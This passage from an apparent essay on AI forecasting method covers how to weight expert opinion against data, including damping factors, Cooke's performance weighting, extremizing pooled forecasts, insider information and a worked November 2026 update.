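- Fast: 46% × (40% + 50%) = 41.4%
- Slower: 54% × (10% + 50%) = 32.4%
- Fast after rescaling: 41.4 / (41.4 + 32.4) = 56%

The discounted opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Opinions with face-value ratios of 9 and 99 would be discounted to 1.7 and 2.0, and no discounted ratio can exceed 1/α, which is 2 here. The reliability model gives the same numbers when n is 1, which means that an uninformative expert would certainly have made the statement. The leaked benchmark calculation also assumed this. Shafer's method is therefore more cautious than the reliability model with n at 0.5, and is useful when the forecaster has no idea what an uninformative expert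 would say.

Shafer's method also deals better with experts who rule scenarios out. Suppose one expert's evidence supports fast progress with 99% and steady progress with 1%, while another's supports a plateau with 99% and steady progress with 1%. Combining them at full weight gives steady progress 100%, although both experts considered it very unlikely, because each gave zero to the scenario the other favoured. The power rule can't fix this, since zero to any positive power is still zero. But discounting the first expert by 1% and the second by 2% leaves about 66% on fast progress, 32% on a plateau and 1% on steady progress. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* uses a similar case to show how much difference a tiny discount can make. Anyone using the power rule should avoid entering a likelihood of zero unless a scenario really is impossible.

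Mercier and colleagues extend the method to sources whose reliability depends on which answer is true, such as a doctor who is good at recognising some diseases but not others. With two scenarios, fast and slow progress, the discount on a claim of fast progress depends on how reliable the expert would be if progress were slow. If an expert recognises breakthroughs but tends to miss slowdowns, the method would therefore discount their claims of fast progress more than their claims of slow progress.

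### The mistake of shrinking towards 50%

Applying λ directly to the probability an expert states shrinks it towards 50%, which can cause large errors when the probabilities are small. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 2% chance, and an expert who also started at 2% studies the question and lowers their estimate to 1%. Halving the log-odds of the expert's 1% turns it into 9%, so a forecaster who moves towards 9% raises their estimate in response to a study that lowered the expert's.

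The same thing happens when someone pools an expert's forecast with 50% to represent doubt. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which an equally weighted logarithmic pool of 0.1% and 50% is about 3%, thirty times the lower forecast. With ten scenarios, the equivalent mistake is to shrink each forecast towards 10%, which makes the result also depend on how many scenarios the forecaster happened to list.

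λ should apply to the expert's change of mind. In the catastrophe example, the expert's odds fell from 1/49 to 1/99, a likelihood ratio of 0.49. Raising that to the power of one half gives 0.70, and the forecast falls from 2% to 1.4%. Amplifying needs the same reference point. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) finds that when the experts' shared prior is known, moving their average away from that prior by the right amount works substantially better than simply averaging.

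To turn an expert's stated probability into a likelihood ratio, the forecaster needs to know what probability the expert started from. If an expert has moved from 20% to 50% on fast progress, the ratio is 4, and with λ at one half, a 46% forecast rises to 63%. If the expert had always said 50%, the forecast would stay at 46%, and if the expert had come down from 80%, it would fall to 30%. The best source for the starting point is an older forecast by the same expert on the same question. If there isn't one, the forecaster has to estimate the starting point and should check how much the result changes with other plausible values.

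## Choosing the factor

Forecasters who damp expert commentary need a value for λ. Ideally they would estimate it from past forecasts, but too few AI questions have resolved, so they will usually do better to fix a value in advance and revise it slowly.

### How many resolved questions it takes

To estimate λ, a forecaster records the sum of the data's log-likelihood ratios and the sum of the experts' for each question before the answer is known. After the questions resolve, a logistic regression finds the multipliers on these sums that make the actual outcomes most probable. The multiplier on the experts' sum is the estimate of λ.

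With n independent questions, the standard error of this estimate is roughly

1 / (s × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

where p is the typical probability of the outcome and s is the standard deviation of the experts' totals. If p is near 50% and s is 1, this simplifies to 2/√n. (An s of 1 means that the experts typically multiply or divide the odds by about 2.7.)

| Resolved questions | Standard error | 95% interval around an estimate of 0.5 |
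|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | −1.25 to 2.25 |
| 50 | 0.28 | −0.05 to 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

If a forecaster estimates the factor at 0.5 from 50 questions, the right value could still be 0 (ignoring the experts) or 1 (giving them full weight). With 400 questions, the forecaster can rule out both extremes but still can't tell 0.35 from 0.65.

Real records are less informative than this. For outcomes with a probability of about 5%, the standard error after 50 questions is 0.65 instead of 0.28. If experts react to the same benchmarks that the forecaster counts, so that the two totals have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error rises from 0.28 to 0.35. Fifty benchmark scores that depend on the same few models provide far less information than 50 independent questions.

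Few AI forecasters have even that many resolved questions. The 2022 tournament had answers to 38 questions after three years, and most were not about AI. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions. Someone who resolves 20 independent questions a year would need two and a half years to reach 50 and 20 years to reach 400. By then the experts and the technology would have changed.

A poor estimate could still be better than a guess. Measured by average squared error, it beats a fixed default only if its standard error is smaller than the default's distance from the true value. The break-even number of questions is therefore 4 divided by the square of that distance:

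- If the default is wrong by 0.5, the estimate is better after about 16 questions.
- If it is wrong by 0.25, the estimate is better after about 64.
- If it is wrong by 0.1, the estimate is better after about 400.

Fixing λ in advance also guards against bias, because a forecaster who chooses λ after reading a statement can damp only the opinions they dislike.

### Crude weights in other fields

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they tried to predict how students and patients would do from several test scores. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared human judges with two kinds of formula. One used weights fitted to past cases. The other put the predictors on a common scale and gave them all the same weight. These are the correlations between predictions and outcomes in three sets of data:

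| Prediction | Cases and predictors | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and beat the fitted weights except where there were many patients per predictor. Dawes explains that fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per predictor to beat equal ones. With two predictors, data and experts, fitting would take 30 to 40 questions. An AI forecaster would probably need more questions than that, because yes-or-no outcomes carry less information than grades.

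Economists have found the same pattern in combining forecasts, where simple combinations repeatedly do better than sophisticated weighted ones. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to error in estimating the weights from a limited sample, and supports this with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier empirical study. *The Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2014) adds that estimating the weights can bias the combination even when every original forecast is unbiased. Estimating the weights also makes the combination more variable, so the supposedly optimal weights may do worse than equal ones.

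These findings support fixing λ, but not specifically at one half. Giving data and expert evidence equal weight means a λ of 1. The psychological results also concern correlations, which measure how well a formula ranks cases, not whether its probabilities are right. If the data and expert totals were equally spread and uncorrelated, forecasts with λ at 0.5 and at 1 would have a correlation of 0.95 in log-odds, so they would rank questions almost identically. But in the opening example they give 63% and 77%, and a ranking cannot show which is better calibrated.

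Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did. Dawes concludes that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. For AI, this suggests giving more weight to a researcher's specific observations, such as where a model still fails, than to their predicted date for AGI.

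### Half model, half manager

The best-known rule for weighting data and judgement equally comes from business forecasting. It is "50% Model + 50% Manager", the subtitle of Blattberg and Hoch's *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). They studied five situations in which companies had both a statistical model and a manager's forecast. In all five, combining the two worked better than using either alone. On average, the combination explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better single input did, a 16% improvement.

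Averaging the model's forecast with the expert's gives half weight to the expert's starting point as well as to the expert's update. Even in log-odds, the average therefore equals a damped update with λ = 1/2 only if the expert started from the model's forecast.

In many companies, a computer produces a forecast and a manager adjusts it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that managers were too optimistic about sales.

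The difference in size probably arises because managers make large changes when they know something specific, such as a planned promotion, and small ones out of habit. A single λ shrinks large and small adjustments by the same proportion, so it cannot reproduce this pattern. An AI forecaster could instead ignore statements that would barely move the forecast and keep most of the effect of those that report something new. The results on direction also suggest using different factors for optimistic and pessimistic statements where the record shows a consistent bias.

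Macroeconomic forecasters have had similar success. *Man vs. Model* (1990) compared models that run mechanically with forecasters who adjust their models, and then compared adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same models. Judgement improved accuracy more often than not, with some significant exceptions.

Sales and economic growth have long histories and frequent outcomes, so managers who forecast them learn quickly whether they were right. Experts who forecast AGI get no such feedback, which is a reason for a lower λ. But models also lack a relevant history for AGI. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* points out that models predict poorly when uncertainty is high or past data are limited, and that managers can then contribute information that nobody has digitized. Both points favor a higher λ. We can't tell from the business studies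 which effect is larger for AI.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) recommends a coefficient of around 0.5 as a robust starting point for correcting an average of several forecasts. This is another case of a fixed value working well, but it doesn't show how far to discount experts relative to data, so citing it in support of a similar damping factor could mislead readers.

### Cooke's performance weighting

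A fixed λ damps a careful expert's opinion as much as a careless one's. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method in the 1980s that weights experts by their measured performance. Analysts have since used it on subjects including volcanic eruptions, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets.

Each expert answers about ten calibration questions from their own field. The experts do not know the answers, but the analyst knows them or will learn them soon. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. The expert then gets two scores.

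The first score, statistical accuracy, is a p-value: the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A calibrated expert's answers should fall below the range 5% of the time, in its lower half 45%, in its upper half 45% and above it 5%. If sᵢ is the actual share in each of these four parts and pᵢ is the expected share, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

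for N questions, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Take two experts with ten questions each:

- For the first, one answer falls below the range, four in the lower half, five in the upper half and none above. The score is 0.68.
- For the second, three fall below, two in the lower half, two in the upper half and three above. The score is 0.0018.

The second expert missed six answers out of ten with ranges that were supposed to miss one.

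The second score, information, measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

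Statistical accuracy dominates the product. If the second expert's ranges were half as wide as the first's, the first would still get about 190 times as much weight. Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

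Ten questions are enough for this because experts differ so much, although even 50 are too few to estimate λ. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best expert's statistical accuracy was on average 890,000 times the worst expert's in 33 studies. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions are enough to identify only large differences.

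#### Results from 49 studies

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. The baseline, a plain average of the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.65 times that of the median of the performance-weighted distribution. The paper describes this as a 65% improvement, and an earlier version, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), put the improvement at 58%. A ratio of 1.65 means that the error fell by about 39%.

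Most of this gain comes from averaging the experts' whole distributions instead of their medians, which brings the ratio to 1.46 even with equal weights. Performance weighting reduces the error by a further 12% or so. For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weighted distributions were both close to the true answer of 200. A forecaster who wants better expert input could therefore start by asking for ranges.

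Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differed in skill. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that any differences between the resulting simulated experts were due to chance. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled versions. If the experts did not differ in skill, this should have happened in only about two or three panels. The researchers estimate that the experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of the panels. In the rest, giving every expert the same λ discards information about their skill.

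### The dispute over cross-validation

A method that chooses weights and tests them on the same questions will look better than it is. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, therefore removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights without it and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant one when they extended the analysis to 40.

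Cooke replied that leaving out one question biases the test. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who predict coin tosses, one always giving heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have done equally well, so their combined forecast for heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing any other toss has the same effect, so each prediction leans away from the actual result.

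The objection is sound, but the example also shows how sensitive the weights are to a single question. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Across the 560 ways of choosing 13 of those questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of the eight received all the weight for some choices and none for others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

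Cooke also disputed Lin and Cheng's data. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) lists large differences between their scores and the published ones. Cooke could not identify the studies behind six of their 28 entries.

Tests with larger groups of held-out questions have favoured Cooke's method. In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke split the questions from each of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Performance weighting won in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 studies in the larger collection.

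These wins are for a combined score that multiplies statistical accuracy by information. On unseen questions in the 49 studies, performance weighting averaged 0.43 for statistical accuracy, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting, and won because its ranges were narrower. Someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights. The evidence on point forecasts is mixed. Cooke mentions an early study that found no significant difference between the two methods in how close their medians were to the truth. In a later analysis that Colson and Cooke describe, performance weighting was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions, though these were far from independent because they came from repeatedly splitting a few dozen studies.

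The method can also discard useful experts. Cooke compares two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it rains every time the forecast is above 50% and never when it is below. The second does better on a standard accuracy score, 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke argues against weighting experts by such scores, because the second forecaster's probabilities are very inaccurate. But someone who knew this record could predict every rainy day from the second forecaster's forecasts. The right correction is extremizing, or pushing those forecasts further from 50%.

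### Could AI forecasters use it?

Performance weighting is hard to apply to published commentary because commentators have not answered the same calibration questions. To use it, a forecaster would need to recruit and interview a panel. Cooke and colleagues advise against simply mailing a questionnaire to many experts, and warn that finding good calibration questions requires close knowledge of the subject.

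The method is practical, though, with eight willing experts. The forecaster could ask each for 90% ranges on ten quantities that will be known within months, such as benchmark scores, Nvidia's revenue and the next correction to US employment figures. The panel can also include a trend model, since Cooke allows an "expert" to be a computer program. The method would then weight the model and the human experts on the same basis, which comes close to measuring what the forecaster otherwise has to guess when choosing λ.

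The panel's weights would be most useful for similar questions over similar periods. To use them for AGI or catastrophic risk, the forecaster would have to assume that skill carries over, but in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-range risk. The calibration questions could still identify an expert whose ranges are far too narrow. That is a good reason to damp that expert's confidence on long-range questions too, though it does not show whose AGI date is best.

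### Setting and revising the factor

For everyone else, one modest argument for a default of 0.5 is that it can't be off by more than 0.5 if the true value is between 0 and 1. This assumes that expert commentary should never be amplified. By the same reasoning, someone who considers values up to 1.5 plausible would start at 0.75.

The forecaster can then vary the default by type of question. The values below are judgements based on the record of AI forecasts, and another forecaster could defend different ones:

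| Question | Starting λ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores up to a year ahead | 0.75 | In the AI Digest survey, forecasters' ranges were about the right width |
| AI capabilities several years ahead | 0.75 for statements that progress will be fast, 0.5 for sceptical ones | Experts have mostly expected too little progress |
| Economic and political effects | 0.5 | The record is short and the errors go both ways |
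| Catastrophic risk | 0.5, with a cap on each source | There is little else to go on, and no record of outcomes to learn from |

λ should fall with the horizon only if the forecaster's likelihood ratios for expert statements are more inflated at long range. A longer horizon is not enough by itself, because both experts and trends become less accurate further ahead. Dawes says of predicting people's careers that the distant future is harder for everyone, and he knows of no evidence that human judgement holds up better than formulas. The ratios may well be more inflated at long range for AGI dates, where experts never find out that they were wrong, but this needs a separate argument each time.

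The forecaster should write down which doubts λ covers. For example, the note might read, "For sceptical statements about capabilities in 2029, λ = 0.5. I have removed repeats and adjusted the likelihood ratios for the experts' employers. λ covers overconfidence and shared reading." If the forecaster later groups these statements and assigns the group an effective number of independent statements, they can see from the note that they are now correcting for shared reading twice and should raise λ.

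The forecaster should also decide in advance how results will change λ. One way is to treat the default as an uncertain estimate and average it with the regression estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error:

new λ = (default / d² + estimate / e²) / (1 / d² + 1 / e²)

Here e is the standard error of the regression estimate and d is the forecaster's uncertainty about the default. With a default of 0.5 and d at 0.25, suppose the resolved questions give an estimate of 0.9:

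- After 5 questions, λ moves to 0.53.
- After 50 questions, it moves to 0.68.
- After 400 questions, it moves to 0.84.

A single spectacular success, such as the DeepMind leader's statement about the Millennium problems, should therefore hardly change λ. A forecaster might review λ after every 25 resolved questions, or when results come out from a large new tournament, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

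This only works if the forecaster saves the prior, the data total and the expert total separately for every question. A record of the final forecasts alone can show that they were overconfident, but not whether expert opinion was the cause.

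## When expert judgement deserves full weight or more

A forecaster who keeps those records may find that the experts deserved more weight than they got. For some statements, there are good reasons to expect this in advance. The expert may know something missing from all the other evidence, or the forecaster may already have discounted the statement without noticing.

### Two people with different facts

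Suppose two people both start with a 50% probability of fast progress. One learns that a large chip factory will open a year early, and the other learns that a new training method works. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 3, so both people now say 75%. Their average is also 75%, but someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds by 3 twice and get 9 to 1, or 90%. The average is too cautious because each person's forecast leaves out the other's fact.

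Extremizing corrects this by pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. Here the right correction doubles the average's log-odds. If both people had learned about the same factory, they would also both say 75%, and 75% would be correct because there would be no second fact to add.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, tested the idea on forecasts of international events. They looked for the number by which to multiply the pooled log-odds to get the best Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better. These are the results for 80 questions with two possible answers:

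| Forecasters | Pooled by | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Everyone else | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Everyone else | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

With a factor of 1.78, a median of 70% becomes 82%. The mean needs a larger factor because random errors pull it towards 50%. If the right answer is 99%, for example, a forecaster can be wrong by much more on the low side than on the high side. This doesn't affect the median, so Baron and colleagues attribute the median's factor to people moderating their forecasts because they know they have seen only part of the evidence. Experts presumably moderate theirs less because they have seen more of it.

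The exact factors probably make extremizing look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose them using the same questions and left out one they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. But the general result has held up elsewhere. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested their method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

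### Extremizing a group and damping its members

These results mostly concern a different quantity than damping does, though they seem to contradict it. In the factory example, each fact counts once at full weight, so λ is 1 for each person even though the average is multiplied by 2. A λ above 1 would push the forecast past 90%, which nobody's evidence supports.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, derive the same weights as Kahn for interchangeable, well-calibrated experts. The weights add up to the effective number of experts, and the experts' average is multiplied by this same number. With ten experts and a correlation of 0.5, each expert gets a weight of 0.18 and the average is multiplied by 1.8. So a forecaster can damp every member of a group and still extremize the group's average. A weight exceeds 1 only when the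 correlation is negative, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call rare in practice.

The serious mistake is to apply λ to a group's average as if the group were one person. Suppose three experts all start at 30%, and after seeing partly different evidence their forecasts average 60% in log-odds. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.5 experts, so a forecaster who also started at 30% would move to 74%. Halving the average's contribution instead gives 44%, which is below the experts' own average.

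Shared information can make even the plain average too extreme. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two analysts each examine two loans and then forecast whether another loan will default, with every default rate equally likely at the start. If both analysts see two defaults, each forecasts 75%. The correct combined forecast depends on how many loans they have in common:

- If they examined four different loans, it is 83%.
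- If one loan is the same, it is 80%.
- If both loans are the same, it is 75%.

Now suppose they have one defaulted loan in common, and the second analyst's other loan was repaid. The analysts say 75% and 50%, for an average of 62.5%. But together they have seen only two defaults and one repayment, which gives 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

AI experts probably resemble the analysts with loans in common. Under the effective-number formula, a factor of 1.78 for a very large group implies a correlation of about 0.56. If the correlation among AI experts who follow the same benchmarks is 0.8, their average should get a factor of at most 1.25. In later research, Baron and colleagues also found groups whose best factor was below 1, presumably because those groups' forecasts were already far too extreme.

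#### Extremizing away from what?

The usual method of extremizing pushes forecasts away from 50%, which can go as badly wrong as shrinking them towards it. Suppose experts start with a 2% probability of an AI catastrophe, and each raises it to 5% after studying different evidence. Extremizing by a factor of 1.55 turns their 5% into 1% if the forecast is pushed away from 50%, but into 8% if it is pushed away from the 2% where they started.

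Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared ways of combining forecasts on 899 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, using a logarithmic score on which lower is better. The plain average of log-odds scored 0.370. Multiplying that average by 1.55, the best factor in hindsight, pushed forecasts away from 50% and improved the score to 0.350. A factor derived from theory, about 1.73 for large groups, did as well. It scored 0.340 when it pushed forecasts away from 36% instead, the share of questions that had resolved positively. Sevilla points out that nobody knew the 36% in advance, so this last result also depends partly on hindsight.

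In a comment on Sevilla's post, one of the researchers behind the theoretical factor suspects that experts' forecasts need less extremizing when they agree closely, because the experts probably know the same things.

### What insiders know first

Employees of AI companies can have information that no public benchmark contains. Anthropic's staff could have noticed the speed-up in their internal models months before METR reported it in November 2026, which surprised the AI Futures Project's forecasters.

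OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem was another case. Earlier that summer, leading human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). People at OpenAI necessarily knew about the solution before the public did.

Suppose one of these employees had hinted at a breakthrough while the forecast was still 5%. If an employee would drop such a hint 30% of the time when a solution was coming and 3% when it was not, the likelihood ratio is 10. Giving the hint full weight would raise the forecast to 34%. Damping it with a λ of one half would raise the forecast only to 14%, losing much of the best evidence available.

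Employees gain from making their company look successful. If this employee would hint at a breakthrough 15% of the time when there was none, the likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the forecast rises only to about 10%. The likelihood ratio should account for how prone each employee is to false hints, because a λ of one half would also damp a careful employee's hints.

Companies may also want to hide results from competitors, so an insider's silence is much weaker evidence than a specific claim. In the example, an employee with real news stays silent 70% of the time, so hearing nothing lowers the forecast only from 5% to 3.7%.

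Inside access also doesn't make every statement from an insider reliable. An employee can observe that a model finished a month-long project, but can only predict when AGI will arrive. Estimates of AI's usefulness fall somewhere between the two in reliability. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A forecaster can therefore give full weight to an insider's account of a completed task while still damping the same person's AGI date. Sincere reports from several colleagues who have used the same internal model still amount to one observation.

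Insiders' knowledge may be becoming more valuable relative to other expertise. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, which makes it easy to get a good forecast based on public information. An expert who only summarises that information adds little. AI progress itself is an exception, since Alexander says that human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. Some of the experts he consulted doubt that this is a real problem. A lack of inside information may explain some of the misses, but not those on benchmarks several years ahead, because no insider could have seen those results either.

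### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) that formulas often predict behaviour better than experts do. He also gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose it gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick to 90%, even if the formula has an excellent record, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

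Damping works badly in this case. If a doctor is 500 times as likely to report the broken leg when the professor is going to stay at home as when the professor is going out, the report at full weight lowers the probability of the professor going out from 90% to 2%. With λ at one half, the probability falls only to 29%, and if the damped ratio is also capped at 3, it falls only to 75%.

The broken-leg problem also arises in AI forecasting. A trend in computing power might point to a much larger training run next spring, but then an engineer reports that an earthquake has destroyed the factory making the chips. The trend doesn't reflect the earthquake, and by the time the damage appears in sales figures, the forecast may be months out of date.

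People too often think they have found a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overriding the formula. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Clinicians did substantially better in at most about one study in six. They did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, even though an interview should be a good chance to discover such a fact.

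The clinicians in this comparison were usually making their own predictions, not correcting a formula's, so it isn't a direct count of mistaken exceptions. The supply-chain forecasts are closer to a direct count, since managers' large adjustments may have been responses to real broken legs, while the small adjustments, which often did harm, probably weren't.

It is possible to calculate how often a claimed broken leg has to be real. Let q be the share of such claims that are true, and suppose that a true one makes the event impossible while a false one leaves the formula's probability p unchanged. The event then has a probability of (1 − q)p, which is below 50% only if

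q > 1 − 1/(2p)

When a formula gives a probability of 90%, betting against it makes sense only if at least 44% of claims that an exception applies are true. At 70%, the threshold is 29%. A forecaster who states probabilities can instead adjust the formula's figure, so if half of such claims are true, the 90% should become 45%.

The evidence for formulas also has limits that matter for AI. Recht (2025) argues that Meehl's result depends on having few possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and on judging predictions only by their average accuracy, conditions under which statistical rules beat intuition "almost by definition". Yearly benchmark forecasts come fairly close to meeting these conditions. But AGI will arrive at most once, and there are no similar cases to average over, so on that question Meehl's result gives little reason to prefer a trend to an expert, and no reason to trust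 the expert.

Many claims about AI that sound like broken legs are really theories. In 2025 some forecasters thought AI would not solve a Millennium Problem because it couldn't produce new concepts. If true, that would have been a good reason to ignore the trend, but nobody had observed this limit directly. A claim that a method *cannot* work needs much more support than a report of an observable event, such as a factory fire.

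### Discounting without a formula

A forecaster may also have discounted an expert before applying λ. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, that advisers' reputations form quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Forecasters could therefore keep discounting an AI expert for one well-known wrong forecast when the rest of the expert's record doesn't justify it.

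Experiments usually measure how far people revise an estimate after seeing an adviser's. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the adviser, and 1 means adopting the adviser's answer. If the adviser and the person being advised are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested high quality.

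People discount advice least when they think the adviser is good. A weight of 0.48 on the advice is almost ideal if the adviser and the recipient are equally accurate, but an expert may be much more accurate. If the expert's errors are typically half as large, the best weight is 0.8, so a person who uses 0.48 makes only 60% of the right adjustment, and halving that adjustment would leave 30%. In the 2022 tournament, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters and far more accurate than the public, so discounting expert opinion twice is probably a bigger danger for amateurs than for superforecasters.

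Better information about the adviser doesn't fully stop people from giving advice too little weight. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants got feedback after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers told them how they compared with their adviser. They still trusted themselves too much and missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from the advice.

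*Receiving other people's advice* reports that people give advice less weight the further it is from their first opinion, and that more knowledgeable people discount it more. Some of this caution may be reasonable, because distant advice sometimes deserves suspicion, as the reliability model implies, and knowledgeable people have less to learn. But advice far from a forecaster's own view could also reveal a serious mistake in that view.

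The experiments do not show that λ should be 1. Their advisers usually gave a separate estimate of something like the distance between two cities, whereas AI experts often react to data that the forecaster has already counted. A deliberate discount for this overlap can be correct even if people's instinctive discount is not, but applying both is a mistake.

In the running example, a λ of one half should take the forecast from 46% to 63%. If the forecaster has already instinctively reduced the statement's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2, the forecast reaches 63% before any damping, and applying λ lowers it to 55%. Someone else can check for this by estimating the ratio without knowing the forecaster's current probability. If the forecaster's estimates are regularly lower, the forecaster should raise λ or stop using it.

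### When to leave out the factor

A statement should keep its whole likelihood ratio, with no λ and no cap, if it meets all of these conditions:

- It reports a specific fact, such as a finished project or a cancelled chip order, that the forecaster has not counted elsewhere.
- The speaker was in a position to observe that fact.
- The likelihood ratio already allows for the chance that the speaker is mistaken or would have said the same thing anyway.
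- Someone will be able to check the fact by a date that the forecaster writes down now.

A bare forecast can't meet the first condition, so it deserves full weight only if the expert has a good calibration record on similar questions and the forecaster has already allowed for overlap with other experts. It deserves more than full weight only if the record shows that the expert is consistently too cautious.

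The forecaster should also keep a list of the exempted statements and how they turned out. Suppose the forecaster set the ratios expecting half of the reports to prove true, but only two of the first ten did. If the reports were independent, a result that poor would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so the next report should start with a lower ratio.

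## A month of evidence worked through

Suppose a forecaster runs a full update at the end of November 2026. The events in this example are real unless marked as invented, but all the likelihoods are illustrative, and another forecaster could defend different ones. The question is when an AI will be able to replace a leading company's whole research staff:

- *Fast*: by the end of 2028, with a prior of 25%
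- *Middle*: from 2029 to 2034, with a prior of 50%
- *Slow*: in 2035 or later, or never, with a prior of 25%

The forecaster last updated in August, so the prior includes nothing from the autumn.

### The data alone

| Evidence | Slow | Middle | Fast | Forecast afterwards (slow, middle, fast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proofs of long-open problems | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11.1%, 44.4%, 44.4% |
| Nvidia's revenue | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5.9%, 47.1%, 47.1% |
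| The white-collar jobs gap | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.6%, 44.0%, 51.4% |

The first three columns of numbers show how likely each item is under each scenario, relative to the slow one. For fast progress, the forecaster multiplies 25 × 4 × 2 × 1.4 to get 280. The middle scenario gets 50 × 2 × 2 × 1.2, or 240, and the slow one stays at 25. Dividing each by the total of 545 gives the last row.

The proofs resolve the Navier–Stokes problem in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. They get the widest spread because the forecaster thinks an AI that can produce them is more likely to be close to doing AI research.

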